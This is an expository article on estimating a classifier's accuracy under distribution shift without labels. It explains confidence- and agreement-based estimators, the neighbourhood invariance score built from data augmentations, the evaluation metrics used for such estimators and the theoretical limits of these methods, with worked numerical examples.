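# Predicting a model's accuracy on shifted, unlabelled data from local smoothness and related geometric measures

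## The problem of estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on labelled examples they kept out of training. This measurement carries over to new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. Often they do not, and accuracy then tends to fall, sometimes slightly and sometimes to near zero. Developers cannot count the classifier's mistakes on new data that nobody has labelled, so they try to predict its accuracy instead. Researchers also call this problem out-of-distribution performance prediction or unsupervised accuracy estimation.

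Most estimators use the classifier's confidence in its predictions or compare the predictions of several classifiers. Others use geometric properties of the learned function, especially whether its prediction stays the same when an input changes slightly.

### The task

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assume that the user has a trained classifier f, labelled validation data from the training distribution, and unlabelled inputs from the shifted distribution. Data from the training distribution are the source data, and the shifted data are the target data. The unknown quantity is the target accuracy:

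accuracy = (number of target inputs xᵢ for which f(xᵢ) equals the true label yᵢ) / n

where n is the number of target inputs. The classifier stays as it is; the aim is to learn how well it does, not to adapt it.

A practitioner who wants to run an X-ray classifier on images from a new hospital needs to know how far to trust it there. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and measures the error in assuming that a model's accuracy on its source data will hold on new, target data. For a range of models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, source accuracy overstated target accuracy by 23 percentage points on average when the new images came from a different collection process, and by 33 points when software had corrupted the images with blur, noise and similar effects. The gap was 87 points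 on a set of photographs chosen to make ImageNet models fail.

Garg and colleagues proved that every estimator depends on some assumption about the shift, because the target inputs could in principle have any labels.

### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) mentions hospitals that stain tissue samples in different colours. The slides look different, but the dye does not affect whether the tissue contains a tumour.

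Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. In another example from Lu and colleagues, different groups of reviewers may follow different standards when they give star ratings. If a generous group gives four stars where a strict group, writing the same words, gives three, a classifier trained on the generous group's reviews will predict too many stars for the strict group. The distribution of inputs may stay the same, in which case no measurement on unlabelled inputs can detect the change.

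Subpopulation shift is a change in the mix of groups, for example towards a group that was rare in training. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a case built on CelebA, a large set of face photographs, in which the classifier decides whether a person is blond. In the source data, most of the blond people are women and most of the men have black hair. The target data consist of blond men. A classifier can do well on the source data by treating sex as a clue to hair colour, but this link is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the source data and not in the target data. Yu and colleagues report that models trained in the ordinary way tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence.

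Actual shifts mix these kinds and can also include inputs unlike anything in training, as when the source data show golden retrievers under the label "dog" and the target data show huskies. Lu and colleagues point out that the covariate-shift assumption helps little in such cases, because a fixed relation between input and label tells us little about regions without source examples. Another kind, label shift, also matters for some of the estimators below. In label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

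### Stating an accuracy and ranking models

"Predicting accuracy" can mean estimating a figure, such as 72%, or giving each model a score that should rise with accuracy, so that a user can pick the best of several models. Yu and colleagues note that only a few methods estimate the figure itself.

A score can rank models correctly without giving their accuracy. Suppose three models have target accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% and receive scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The order is correct, but reading the scores as accuracies gives errors of 19, 28 and 37 percentage points. Conversely, if ten models all have target accuracies between 80% and 81%, an estimator that always returns 80.5% is never off by more than half a point but cannot rank them.

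A user can convert a score into an estimated accuracy by fitting a line, but fitting it requires some known accuracies. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, fitted theirs on models trained on other domains, whose true accuracies on the target set they already knew. Guillory and colleagues fitted theirs on artificially corrupted images, which keep their original labels, and then applied it to natural shifts. A line fitted on one kind of data may be less accurate on another. When Garg and colleagues fitted a line on familiar subpopulations of animals and applied it to new ones, it reduced the average error of one confidence-based estimator from 24.4 points to 13.3. A different estimator had an average error of 10.2 points without a fitted line.

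*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes evaluating one fixed model on many unlabelled datasets from ranking many models on one unlabelled dataset. The distinction matters because a score that tracks how one network's accuracy falls as images get blurrier may still fail to rank two networks by accuracy.

### How researchers grade an estimator

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true accuracy, in percentage points. It grades stated figures.

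For scores, researchers plot each model as a point, with its score on one axis and its true accuracy on the other, and draw the straight line that fits best. The coefficient of determination, R², is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean accuracy)

An R² of 1 means that all points lie on the line. With a single score and a least-squares fit to the same points, R² equals the square of the Pearson correlation.

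Rank correlations use only the order of the models. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models and asks whether score and accuracy put the two in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D pairs in opposite order and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Spearman's rho works from dᵢ, the difference between a model's rank by score and its rank by accuracy:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ both run from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they match. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by score and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 by accuracy. Nine of the ten pairs agree, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The rank differences are 0, 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The same swap lowers τ by 0.2 and ρ by 0.1, so a τ from one paper is not directly comparable with a ρ from another. Ng and colleagues report τ, and Yu and colleagues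 report ρ.

Yu and colleagues prefer rho to R² and show why with three plots, each for a different score on sets of images in several artistic styles. In one, R² was 0.912 although rho was only 0.475. A few models with very low accuracy lay far from the rest, and a line from them to the main group accounts for most of the variation, however badly the score orders the models within that group. In another, R² was 0.881 and rho was −0.911. The score fell as accuracy rose, so a user who picked the model with the highest score would have picked one of the worst, but R² hides this because squaring the correlation removes its sign. The user could reverse the score, but would need labels to know that it should be reversed. In the third plot, R² understated how well the score ordered the models, at 0.475 compared with a rho of 0.793, because accuracy rose with the score along a curve instead of a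 line.

Rho can also mislead, because it gives the order of bad models as much weight as the order of good ones. On a very hard set of photographs where most models fail, Yu and colleagues found a score with a rho of only 0.417, yet 82% of the models it placed in the top tenth belonged there. Both coefficients also depend on the model pool, which is the set of models used to compute them. Several earlier papers used pools of models that shared one architecture and mostly reported values above 0.95. Yu and colleagues mix architectures, which is harder and closer to the choice a practitioner faces.

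### Estimators that use confidence or agreement

A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1 so that the numbers sum to 1. The largest number is the classifier's confidence. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if it is correct on a fraction p of the inputs to which it gives confidence p. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy, so its accuracy can be estimated without labels. But Guillory and colleagues found that average confidence on shifted images was higher than accuracy.

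Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, counts the inputs whose confidence is below a threshold instead of averaging confidence. It uses labelled source validation data to set the threshold so that the share of inputs below it equals the source error. If source error is 10%, for example, 10% of source validation inputs fall below the threshold. If 28% of target inputs fall below the same threshold, predicted target error is 28% and predicted accuracy is 72%. The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, since only the totals have to match. ATC can measure confidence by the largest softmax value or by negative entropy, which is high when the softmax output is concentrated on few classes.

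Uniformly inflated confidence therefore does ATC no harm, because the threshold rises with it. ATC's estimate becomes unreliable when the right threshold for the target data differs from the one for the source data. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. Some classes need more confidence than others before a prediction is reliable, so a single threshold gives a misleading estimate when a class that was scarce in training becomes common in the target data.

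Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed, subtracts the drop in average confidence from source accuracy:

predicted accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

If a classifier has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on source data, and 83% average confidence on target data, DoC predicts a target accuracy of 78%. The classifier is overconfident by five points on the source data, and DoC subtracts those five points from its target confidence. If overconfidence grows under the shift, the prediction is still too high. Guillory and colleagues also used the difference in average confidence as the input to a fitted line, as described above.

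Agreement is the share of inputs on which two models predict the same class, and it needs no labels. The simplest estimator trains two models and takes their disagreement on the target data as the error. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found something more useful. On many shifts, if one plots the target accuracy of a large number of networks against their source accuracy, the points lie close to a line once both axes have gone through the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Where that holds, the agreement between pairs of networks also lies on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A user can therefore fit the line on agreement and apply it to accuracy:

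Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

For CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of a standard set of small photographs, Baek and colleagues obtained a = 0.857 and b = −0.205 from agreement. These values predict about 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 for a network with 90% source accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies, which requires labels, predicts about 80.6%. A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement between each pair of models on the target data and solves for all the accuracies together, which requires at least three models.

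On a set of cancer-tissue images from several hospitals, neither accuracy nor agreement lay on a line, and ALine-D was off by 5.5 percentage points on average. Users can anticipate this failure because they can see the scatter in agreement without labels. The slopes matched for neural networks but not for the other model families that Baek and colleagues tried, such as random forests.

Confidence optimal transport (COT), from Lu and colleagues, also assumes that the classes occur in the target data in the same proportions as in the source data. It takes a list of labels in those proportions, one for each target input, and assigns them to the inputs so that the average of one minus the softmax value for the assigned label is as small as possible. This average is the predicted error.

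A classifier whose source data contained equal numbers of cats and dogs labels four target inputs as cats, with confidence 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 84%. COT must assign two dog labels to match the source proportions, and it assigns them to the two least certain inputs. The transport costs are 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7, which average 0.41, so the predicted accuracy is 59%. If half of the animals are dogs, the true accuracy is 50%. Lu and colleagues prove that COT never predicts a smaller error than average confidence does.

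The thresholded form, COTT, uses costs the way ATC uses confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of source validation inputs with costs at or above it equals the source error. The share of target inputs at or above that threshold is then the predicted error. With a threshold of 0.5, the four animals give a predicted accuracy of 50%. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, COTT had a clearly lower MAE than ATC on new subpopulations. On a set of online comments in which the class proportions had changed, however, it overestimated the error, with an MAE of 4.7 points against ATC's 2.3. Published COT figures are not all comparable, because Deng and colleagues assume equally frequent classes instead of the source proportions.

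### Why look at the geometry of the function

ATC, DoC, COT and COTT all start from softmax values, which can become unreliable under distribution shift, when users need them. Garg and colleagues note that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on unseen domains. In one test by Lu and colleagues on new subpopulations of objects, ATC predicted errors of about 10% for some shifts on which the classifier was wrong nearly every time. Some measures computed from a network's output can still be useful despite miscalibration. Yu and colleagues found calibration much worse on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches than on the source photographs of ImageNet, but agreement still ranked models well on the cell images.

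Ng and colleagues also objected that estimators of this type act only on the last layer and so give no insight into why a model generalises. For their alternative, they assumed that real inputs lie near a data manifold, a set of much lower dimension than the whole input space. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, are not photographs of anything. Local manifold smoothness is how little the classifier's output changes as an input moves a short way along that set, for instance when software slightly alters a photograph or rewords a sentence. They expected that classifiers less sensitive to such changes would generalise better. Their measure counts predicted classes and ignores the softmax values, so inflated confidence cannot distort it directly.

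A classifier can give the same prediction for every altered copy of an input and still be wrong. One that puts every input in the same class is perfectly smooth but mostly wrong, and one that has learned to judge hair colour by sex may call a blond man "not blond" in every copy of his photograph. Whether smoothness tracks accuracy in the classifiers people actually train is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one generates the altered copies.

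## How neighbourhood invariance is computed

Neighbourhood invariance (NI) measures a classifier's smoothness. One makes altered copies of an input, records the class the classifier predicts for each copy, and calculates the share of copies that fall in the most common class. The NI score is the average of this share over the target data. Older measures of smoothness are based on how fast a function's output changes, and their shortcomings explain much of NI's design.

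### Lipschitz constants and gradients

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The smallest such K is the function's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. For a classifier, f(x) has to be the list of class scores, because the predicted class jumps from one value to another.

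The constant is related to the input gradient ∇ₓf(x), whose norm is the rate at which the output changes when the input moves in the steepest direction. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) sets out the connection for a function with one output. If the function has Lipschitz constant K, its gradient norm never exceeds K. Conversely, if a differentiable function's gradient norm is at most K everywhere, the function satisfies the inequality above. For a function with several outputs, the Jacobian, the matrix of all the partial derivatives, replaces the gradient.

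No general formula gives the exact K of a large network, so researchers usually compute an upper bound. If two functions have constants K₁ and K₂, their composition satisfies the inequality with K₁K₂, so multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network. The common activation functions have a constant of 1, so they do not change the product. For a linear layer and Euclidean distance, the constant is the layer's largest singular value, which is the most the layer can stretch a vector.

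This bound can be far too high. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4. Together, the layers multiply both coordinates by 0.2, so the true constant is 0.2. *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* (2026), a paper on controlling walking robots, uses such bounds but cautions that they may substantially overestimate the true constant.

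Even the exact Lipschitz constant would describe the worst case over the whole input space, most of which lies far from the data manifold. A classifier's scores may change abruptly among patterns of random pixels and hardly at all among photographs, and its Lipschitz constant will reflect the abrupt changes. In one experiment, Rosca and colleagues forced every layer of a small network to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and accuracy fell sharply. Penalising the gradient near the training data did not cause this drop. A network can therefore be smooth near the data without being smooth everywhere.

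One could instead measure the gradient norm at each target input. This norm is local, but it describes an infinitesimal step in the steepest direction, which may not lead towards any realistic input. It also depends on the scale of the outputs, since doubling all the class scores doubles both the gradient norm and K without changing any prediction.

Accuracy depends on whether the predicted class changes. Rosca and colleagues cite a result that the class cannot change within a certain distance of x, and that this distance is proportional to the margin (the gap between the top class score and the runner-up) divided by K. Using the bound of 4 instead of the true 0.2 in the example above would make the guaranteed distance 20 times too short. Ng and colleagues tried predicting accuracy from the product of the layers' squared singular values, which is the square of the usual bound, and found correlations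 close to zero or negative.

### The 2022 definition

Ng and colleagues first defined their measure on the data manifold, M. The manifold neighbourhood N(x, r) of an input x contains the points of M within a distance r of x, inclusive. They measure this distance in a straight line through the input space, so where the manifold curves back on itself, the neighbourhood can include points that are far from x along the manifold.

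A classifier divides the neighbourhood into regions, one for each class it predicts there. The share of class j is

pⱼ(x) = (size of the part of N(x, r) where f(x′) = j) / (size of N(x, r))

and the smoothness of f at x is the largest share:

μ(f, x) = maxⱼ pⱼ(x)

With k classes, μ ranges from 1/k, when all classes have equal shares, to 1, when the prediction is the same throughout. A larger r usually brings more regions into the neighbourhood and lowers μ.

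The formula uses neither the true label nor the model's prediction for x. If x lies in a small pocket of "dog" surrounded by "cat", μ is the share of neighbours predicted "cat". In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2023) name leaving out the prediction for x as one difference from an earlier perturbation score by Aithal K and colleagues, which uses that prediction as the reference.

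Nobody knows the manifold of photographs or product reviews, so μ can't be computed from this definition. The 2022 method instead draws random variations of x from a distribution q(x′|x) and counts how many the model assigns to each class. For q, Ng and colleagues used data augmentation, which normally serves to add slightly altered copies of training examples to a training set. They acknowledged that each choice of augmentation implicitly defines its own manifold.

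### From a manifold to a set of transformations

The 2023 version drops the manifold from the definition. It starts from a set of transformations g, each with a magnitude m(g), and keeps those below a limit r:

G_r = {g : m(g) < r}

For rotations, the magnitude is the angle, so G₃₀ contains all rotations of less than 30 degrees. The neighbourhood of x is now the set of all g(x) for g in G_r. The class shares and their maximum are computed as before, but over this new neighbourhood, and the score is now called "neighbourhood invariance".

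With this definition, users can sample from the neighbourhood, for example by rotating an image by up to 30 degrees, and can directly control its size. The earlier method only approximated a neighbourhood on an unknown set, with no way to check the approximation.

However, the new definition ties the neighbourhood less closely to real data. The transformed copies need not be realistic. If the set of transformations includes erasing, a photograph with a blank rectangle in the middle belongs to the neighbourhood. The transformations also don't cover all the ways in which real inputs vary. Rotating a photograph of a dog, for example, never changes the breed. And because magnitudes come in different units, such as degrees or percentages of words, two kinds of transformation can't be compared at a common radius. A score of 0.9 under rotation and a score of 0.8 under erasing are therefore not directly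 comparable.

Ng and colleagues also dropped the assumption that inputs lie near a manifold. They instead assumed covariate shift and required that a transformed input still have a well-defined label. The computation changed little, since both versions use data augmentation to draw random copies of an input.

### The algorithm

The set of possible transformations is usually too large to go through, so the method estimates μ from a sample. For each target input x:

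1. Draw 10 transformations at random from G_r and apply each to x. Add x itself, unaltered, which makes 11 copies.
2. Run the classifier on all 11 and record the predicted classes.
3. Find the most common class ŷ and divide its count by 11.

The average over the m target inputs is the classifier's NI. In symbols, with N = 11 and g₁, …, g_N the sampled transformations including the identity,

μ(f, x) = (number of i for which f(gᵢ(x)) = ŷ) / N

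NI = (1/m) Σᵢ μ(f, xᵢ)

In an example with three target photographs, the classifier labels all 11 copies of the first "dog". It labels 8 copies of the second "cat" and 3 "dog", and 6 copies of the third "truck" and 5 "car". The modal shares are 11/11, 8/11 and 6/11, or 1, 0.727 and 0.545, and their average is 0.758.

The 0.758 is a score for comparing classifiers, not an estimate that 75.8% of predictions are correct. Estimating accuracy still requires fitting a line, as described above.

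The copies depend only on the inputs, so a user can generate them once and run every classifier on the same set. This makes a comparison fairer, since no classifier gets easier copies than another. For a target set of 2,000 reviews, each classifier has to make 22,000 predictions instead of 2,000. Far fewer may be enough, since in a test on one set of reviews, using the original and a single altered copy ranked models almost as well as using 100 copies.

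With a single altered copy, the modal share is 1 if the two predictions match and 1/2 if they differ. The average over the dataset is then (1 + a)/2, where a is the share of inputs on which the predictions match. NI therefore ranks classifiers by how often their predictions stay the same after a small change to the input, whereas the agreement-based estimators compare the predictions of two different models.

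The maximum ignores how the remaining copies are distributed. If 6 copies go to "truck" and 5 to "car", the share is 6/11, and it is still 6/11 if the other 5 go to five different classes. Ng and colleagues therefore also tried the negative entropy of the class shares,

μ(f, x) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x)

which is 0 when all copies fall in one class and becomes more negative as they spread out. With natural logarithms, it is −0.69 in the first case and −1.42 in the second. On most of their metrics, this variant did about as well as the maximum or slightly worse, so they kept the simpler score. It uses the shares of predicted classes, whereas the negative-entropy form of ATC uses softmax values.

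### Transformations for images and text

Ng and colleagues used four transformations for images and four for text. They set the limits of each transformation by following the recommendations in the original papers. Tuning these limits for the best correlation with target accuracy would have required target labels.

| Transformation | What it does | Limit in the 2023 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | applies randomly chosen image operations | strength setting of 15; three operations per copy for ImageNet models, one for smaller models |
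| Translation | shifts the image horizontally and vertically | 10% of the image's size in each direction |
| Erasing | removes a random rectangular patch | 33% of the image's area |
| Flip and crop | mirrors the image half of the time, cuts out a region and resizes it | region no smaller than 8% of the image's area |
| SSMBA | corrupts a text and reconstructs it | 15% of tokens |
| EDA | replaces words with synonyms, and inserts, swaps and deletes words | 10% of tokens |
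| Back-translation | translates a text into another language and back | sampling temperature of 0.7 |
| Random replacement | replaces tokens with random ones | 15% of tokens |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The sampling temperature in back-translation controls how often the translation system picks a less likely word, so a higher temperature gives freer paraphrases. The 2022 experiments translated text into German and back.

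Some of these changes are much milder than others. Translation by a tenth of the width leaves nearly all of the image in view. The small images in these experiments are 32 by 32 pixels, so a crop that keeps 8% of the area is a patch of about 9 by 9 pixels, which may not contain the object. In 2022, Ng and colleagues used flip and crop, along with random replacement, as crude baselines that the other neighbourhoods were meant to improve on.

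Text needs more elaborate methods because a small change can easily make a sentence ungrammatical or alter its meaning. The method in *SSMBA* (Ng, Cho and Ghassemi, 2020) comes closest to the original idea of moving along a manifold. It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a clean input from a corrupted one. Corrupting a sentence moves it off the manifold of natural language, and reconstructing it moves it back, usually to a slightly different point.

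SSMBA's autoencoder is a masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing words from the words on either side. SSMBA first selects a percentage of the tokens. It replaces 80% of these with a blank marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The language model then fills in the sentence by sampling from the words to which it assigns high probability. In one of the Amazon review datasets that Ng, Cho and Ghassemi used, the average review had 67 tokens. At a selection rate of 15%, SSMBA would select about ten of them, replace eight with blank markers and one with a random token, and leave one unchanged.

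A mathematical result about denoising autoencoders supports this approach. When an input is repeatedly corrupted and reconstructed, the distribution of the samples approaches the true data distribution as the number of training examples grows. Real language models have finite training data, so the result doesn't guarantee that any particular copy is natural.

Easy Data Augmentation (EDA) and random replacement have no such reconstruction step. EDA may delete a verb or swap two words without repairing the sentence, and random replacement substitutes words without regard to whether they fit.

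### Why the label has to survive

A classifier's NI is highest when it gives the same answer to every copy. This makes sense only if the same answer is right for every copy, and a transformation can break this condition in two ways.

A transformation can destroy an image's label. Most handwritten digits, for example, are no longer digits when mirrored. Ng and colleagues argue that a classifier's outputs for such images should be close to random, so every classifier would score about 1/k, where k is the number of classes. With only 11 copies the score would be somewhat higher, because the largest of several random counts tends to exceed their average. A classifier guessing between two classes would average 0.62 instead of 0.5. In either case, the score doesn't separate good classifiers from bad ones.

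A transformation can also change the correct label. Suppose SSMBA blanks out "broke" in "The blender broke after two days" and the language model fills in "improved". A good classifier will predict more stars for the new sentence, which lowers its NI even though the new prediction is correct. A classifier that ignores the verb keeps its prediction and gets a higher score. This problem is worse in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Changing a single word can reverse the answer in that task, whereas turning a five-star review into a one-star review usually requires changing many.

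When researchers use SSMBA to create extra training data, its original purpose, they can relabel the copies with a trained model, which Ng, Cho and Ghassemi recommend for sensitive tasks. NI has no relabelling step and treats every change of prediction as instability.

To catch unsuitable transformations, Ng and colleagues propose comparing the entropy of the classifier's softmax output before and after each transformation. If sⱼ is the softmax value for class j, the entropy is

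H(x) = −Σⱼ sⱼ log sⱼ

and the quantity to check is the average of H(g(x)) − H(x) over the images. Entropy is low when the output is concentrated on one class and high when it is spread over many. A transformation that removes the information needed for classification should therefore raise it.

Suppose a classifier's softmax output for an image is (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), which has an entropy of 0.39 in natural logarithms. Shifting the image slightly changes the output to (0.88, 0.06, 0.06) and raises the entropy by 0.06, to 0.45. Erasing a large patch instead changes the output to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and raises the entropy by 0.64, to 1.03. If most images behave this way, the user should keep the shift and drop the erasing.

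Ng and colleagues tried the check on networks trained to read house numbers in street photographs and then applied to handwritten digits. Most of the twelve transformations gave similarly useful scores as long as the average entropy difference stayed below about 0.1. Erasing and flip-and-crop had much larger differences, and their scores failed to rank the networks.

The figure of 0.1 comes from this one experiment with ten classes, and there is no reason to expect it to suit a task with a thousand classes, where entropy can rise much further. The check also works only for the first kind of failure. If "improved" replaces "broke", the classifier may label the new sentence as confidently as the old one, so the entropy hardly changes even though the correct label has. The check can also miss failures of the first kind, when a network confidently assigns a class to an image with nothing recognisable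 left in it. Ng and colleagues advise practitioners to verify their estimates on a labelled test set. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow for a user who chose NI because they had no labels.

The strength of the transformations matters as well as their type. If the changes are tiny, each classifier predicts the same label for every copy of an input, so all the scores are close to 1. If the changes are too strong, they no longer preserve the correct label. As Ng and colleagues increased the share of tokens that SSMBA corrupts, the correlation between invariance and accuracy rose and then fell.

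### What a user needs

Computing NI requires unlabelled target inputs, a set of suitable transformations, and the ability to run the classifier and see which class it predicts. It does not require the classifier's weights, gradients or training data, so the classifier can be a black box, such as a commercial service that returns only a class name.

Two optional steps need additional data. The entropy check uses softmax values, which some services withhold, and fitting a line requires known accuracies. A user with only one classifier has nothing to rank, and without a fitted line, a score of 0.758 gives little indication of whether that classifier is good enough to use.

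## What theory allows

No score computed from unlabelled target data can give a classifier's accuracy under every possible shift. NI is further limited because it uses no labels, not even those of the source data. Added assumptions can still connect stability with accuracy, or put an upper limit on target error.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove their impossibility result for a user who knows far more than any real user could, namely the joint distribution of source inputs and labels, pₛ(x, y), and the distribution of target inputs, pₜ(x). Only pₜ(y|x), the probability of each label given a target input, is unknown. The user can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions about the shift allow only one pₜ(y|x).

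If only one possibility remains, the user can simply calculate the expected accuracy. The argument for the converse, with classes 0 and 1, has four steps:

1. Suppose that two candidates for pₜ(y|x), p and p′, both fit everything the user knows but differ on some inputs that occur in the target data.
2. Construct a classifier f that predicts 0 wherever p gives class 1 a higher probability than p′ does, and 1 wherever p gives it a lower probability.
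3. On all of these inputs, f is more likely to be wrong if p is true than if p′ is true. On the remaining inputs the candidates agree, so the total error of f is higher under p.
4. The user's information is the same in both cases. Any estimator must therefore return the same figure for both, and at least one of the two answers is wrong.

The proof uses a classifier f chosen to suit the two candidates. For another classifier, the differences may cancel, so an estimator can still be right in a particular case.

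Suppose a classifier labels a patient ill whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. In the source data, half of the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in the X-rays of 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones. So the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 60% of the X-rays show a shadow. At a new hospital, 84% of the X-rays show one.

Under covariate shift, a patient with a shadow still has a 75% chance of being ill, and a patient without one still has an 87.5% chance of being healthy. The accuracy at the new hospital is then 0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 87.5% = 77%. Under label shift, the proportion of ill patients with a shadow and the proportion of healthy patients with a shadow are the same as before, so 90% of the new patients must be ill. The accuracy is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%. The images are consistent with both assumptions, so we cannot tell from them which accuracy is right.

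A user who knows which kind of shift has occurred can estimate accuracy by reweighting the labelled source examples. Garg and colleagues give the weights as pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) for covariate shift and pₜ(y)/pₛ(y) for label shift. The covariate-shift weights work only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data, so they cannot be used for the huskies in the earlier example.

Guarantees for particular estimators depend on assumptions too. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC recovers the true accuracy in a toy problem with one reliable and one spurious feature, provided the shift changes only how often the spurious feature matches the label. If the shift also narrows the range of the reliable feature, ATC overestimates accuracy.

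### Opposite and constant classifiers

In a two-class task, every classifier has an opposite that always predicts the other class. If a classifier labels 8 of 11 copies "cat" and 3 "dog", its opposite labels 8 "dog" and 3 "cat", so the modal share is 8/11 for both. The two classifiers have equal NI on every dataset and under every set of transformations, but if one has accuracy a, the other has accuracy 1 − a. If their accuracies are 90% and 10%, any formula that predicts accuracy from NI alone must be wrong by at least 40 percentage points for one of them. The entropy version of NI has the same problem. With more than two classes, consistently swapping the class names in a classifier's predictions also leaves both versions of NI unchanged but can change its accuracy.

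Here the labels are fixed and the classifier varies, the reverse of Garg and colleagues' setup. The problem therefore remains even under covariate shift, when source labels might determine the accuracy. Ng and colleagues assume covariate shift, but NI doesn't use the source labels that would make this assumption informative.

Checking source accuracy exposes a classifier that always gives the opposite answer to a good one, but not a classifier that is right on the source data and wrong on the target data. In the CelebA case described above, the target data consist of blond men, who are rare in the source data. A classifier that calls every copy of every target photograph "blond" and one that calls every copy "not blond" both have an NI of 1, and both may do well on the source data, but their target accuracies are 100% and 0%.

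A constant classifier also has an NI of 1, but its accuracy is just the share of the data in the class it predicts, which is 10% if there are ten equally common classes. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the target data are close enough to the source data for predictions to vary. In a small experiment with points around a hypersphere, they found that the correlation between NI and accuracy fell with distance from the source data and eventually became negative. A user can detect a constant classifier by counting its predictions per class. This check doesn't help with the blond men, because a perfect classifier would also predict a single class for them.

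### What low invariance rules out

NI does imply an upper limit on one kind of accuracy. Suppose that the transformations preserve the label, so that every copy of input xᵢ has the true label yᵢ. The share of copies that the classifier gets right is then the share it puts in class yᵢ, which cannot exceed the share in the most common class. Averaging over the m inputs gives

accuracy on copies = (1/m) Σᵢ p_yᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ) = NI

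In the earlier example, the most common class for each photograph has 11, 8 and 6 copies, so the classifier can be right on at most 25 of the 33 copies, or 75.8%. It reaches this limit only if the most common class is correct for all three photographs. If that class is wrong for all three, accuracy on the copies may be zero.

With two classes, the share of correct copies of an input is either its modal share or one minus that share. Accuracy on the copies therefore lies between 1 − NI and NI. An NI of 0.6 puts it between 40% and 60%, whereas an NI of 0.95 allows anything from 5% to 95%. A higher NI allows higher accuracy but also widens the range of possible values.

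The limit applies to the copies, not to the original inputs. A classifier could be right on every original but give scattered answers on the copies, and so have perfect accuracy with low NI. The limit carries over only if the originals are about as hard to classify as their copies. This is plausible for a photograph shifted by a few pixels, which could easily have been taken that way, but much less plausible for one with a third of its area erased.

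One can also write the relation as an equation:

accuracy on copies = NI − (1/m) Σᵢ [maxⱼ pⱼ(xᵢ) − p_yᵢ(xᵢ)]

The subtracted term is zero for every input whose most common class is correct. NI ranks classifiers in the same order as their accuracy on the copies if this term is about the same for all of them, or larger for the less invariant ones. The definition of NI doesn't guarantee either condition.

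### When neighbourhoods connect a class

Suppose that the target data form four equal clusters, A, B, C and D. A and B contain cats, C and D contain dogs, and no transformation leads from one cluster to another. A classifier that predicts a single class within each cluster has an NI of 1. There are 16 ways to assign "cat" or "dog" to the clusters:

| Clusters labelled correctly | Accuracy | Number of assignments | NI |
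|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that chains of small transformations connect A with B and C with D. A perfectly invariant classifier must then give A and B the same label, and likewise C and D. Only four assignments remain, with accuracies of 0%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The two at 50% are constant classifiers, so requiring both classes to appear in the predictions rules them out. One labelled example is then enough to tell whether the accuracy is 0% or 100%.

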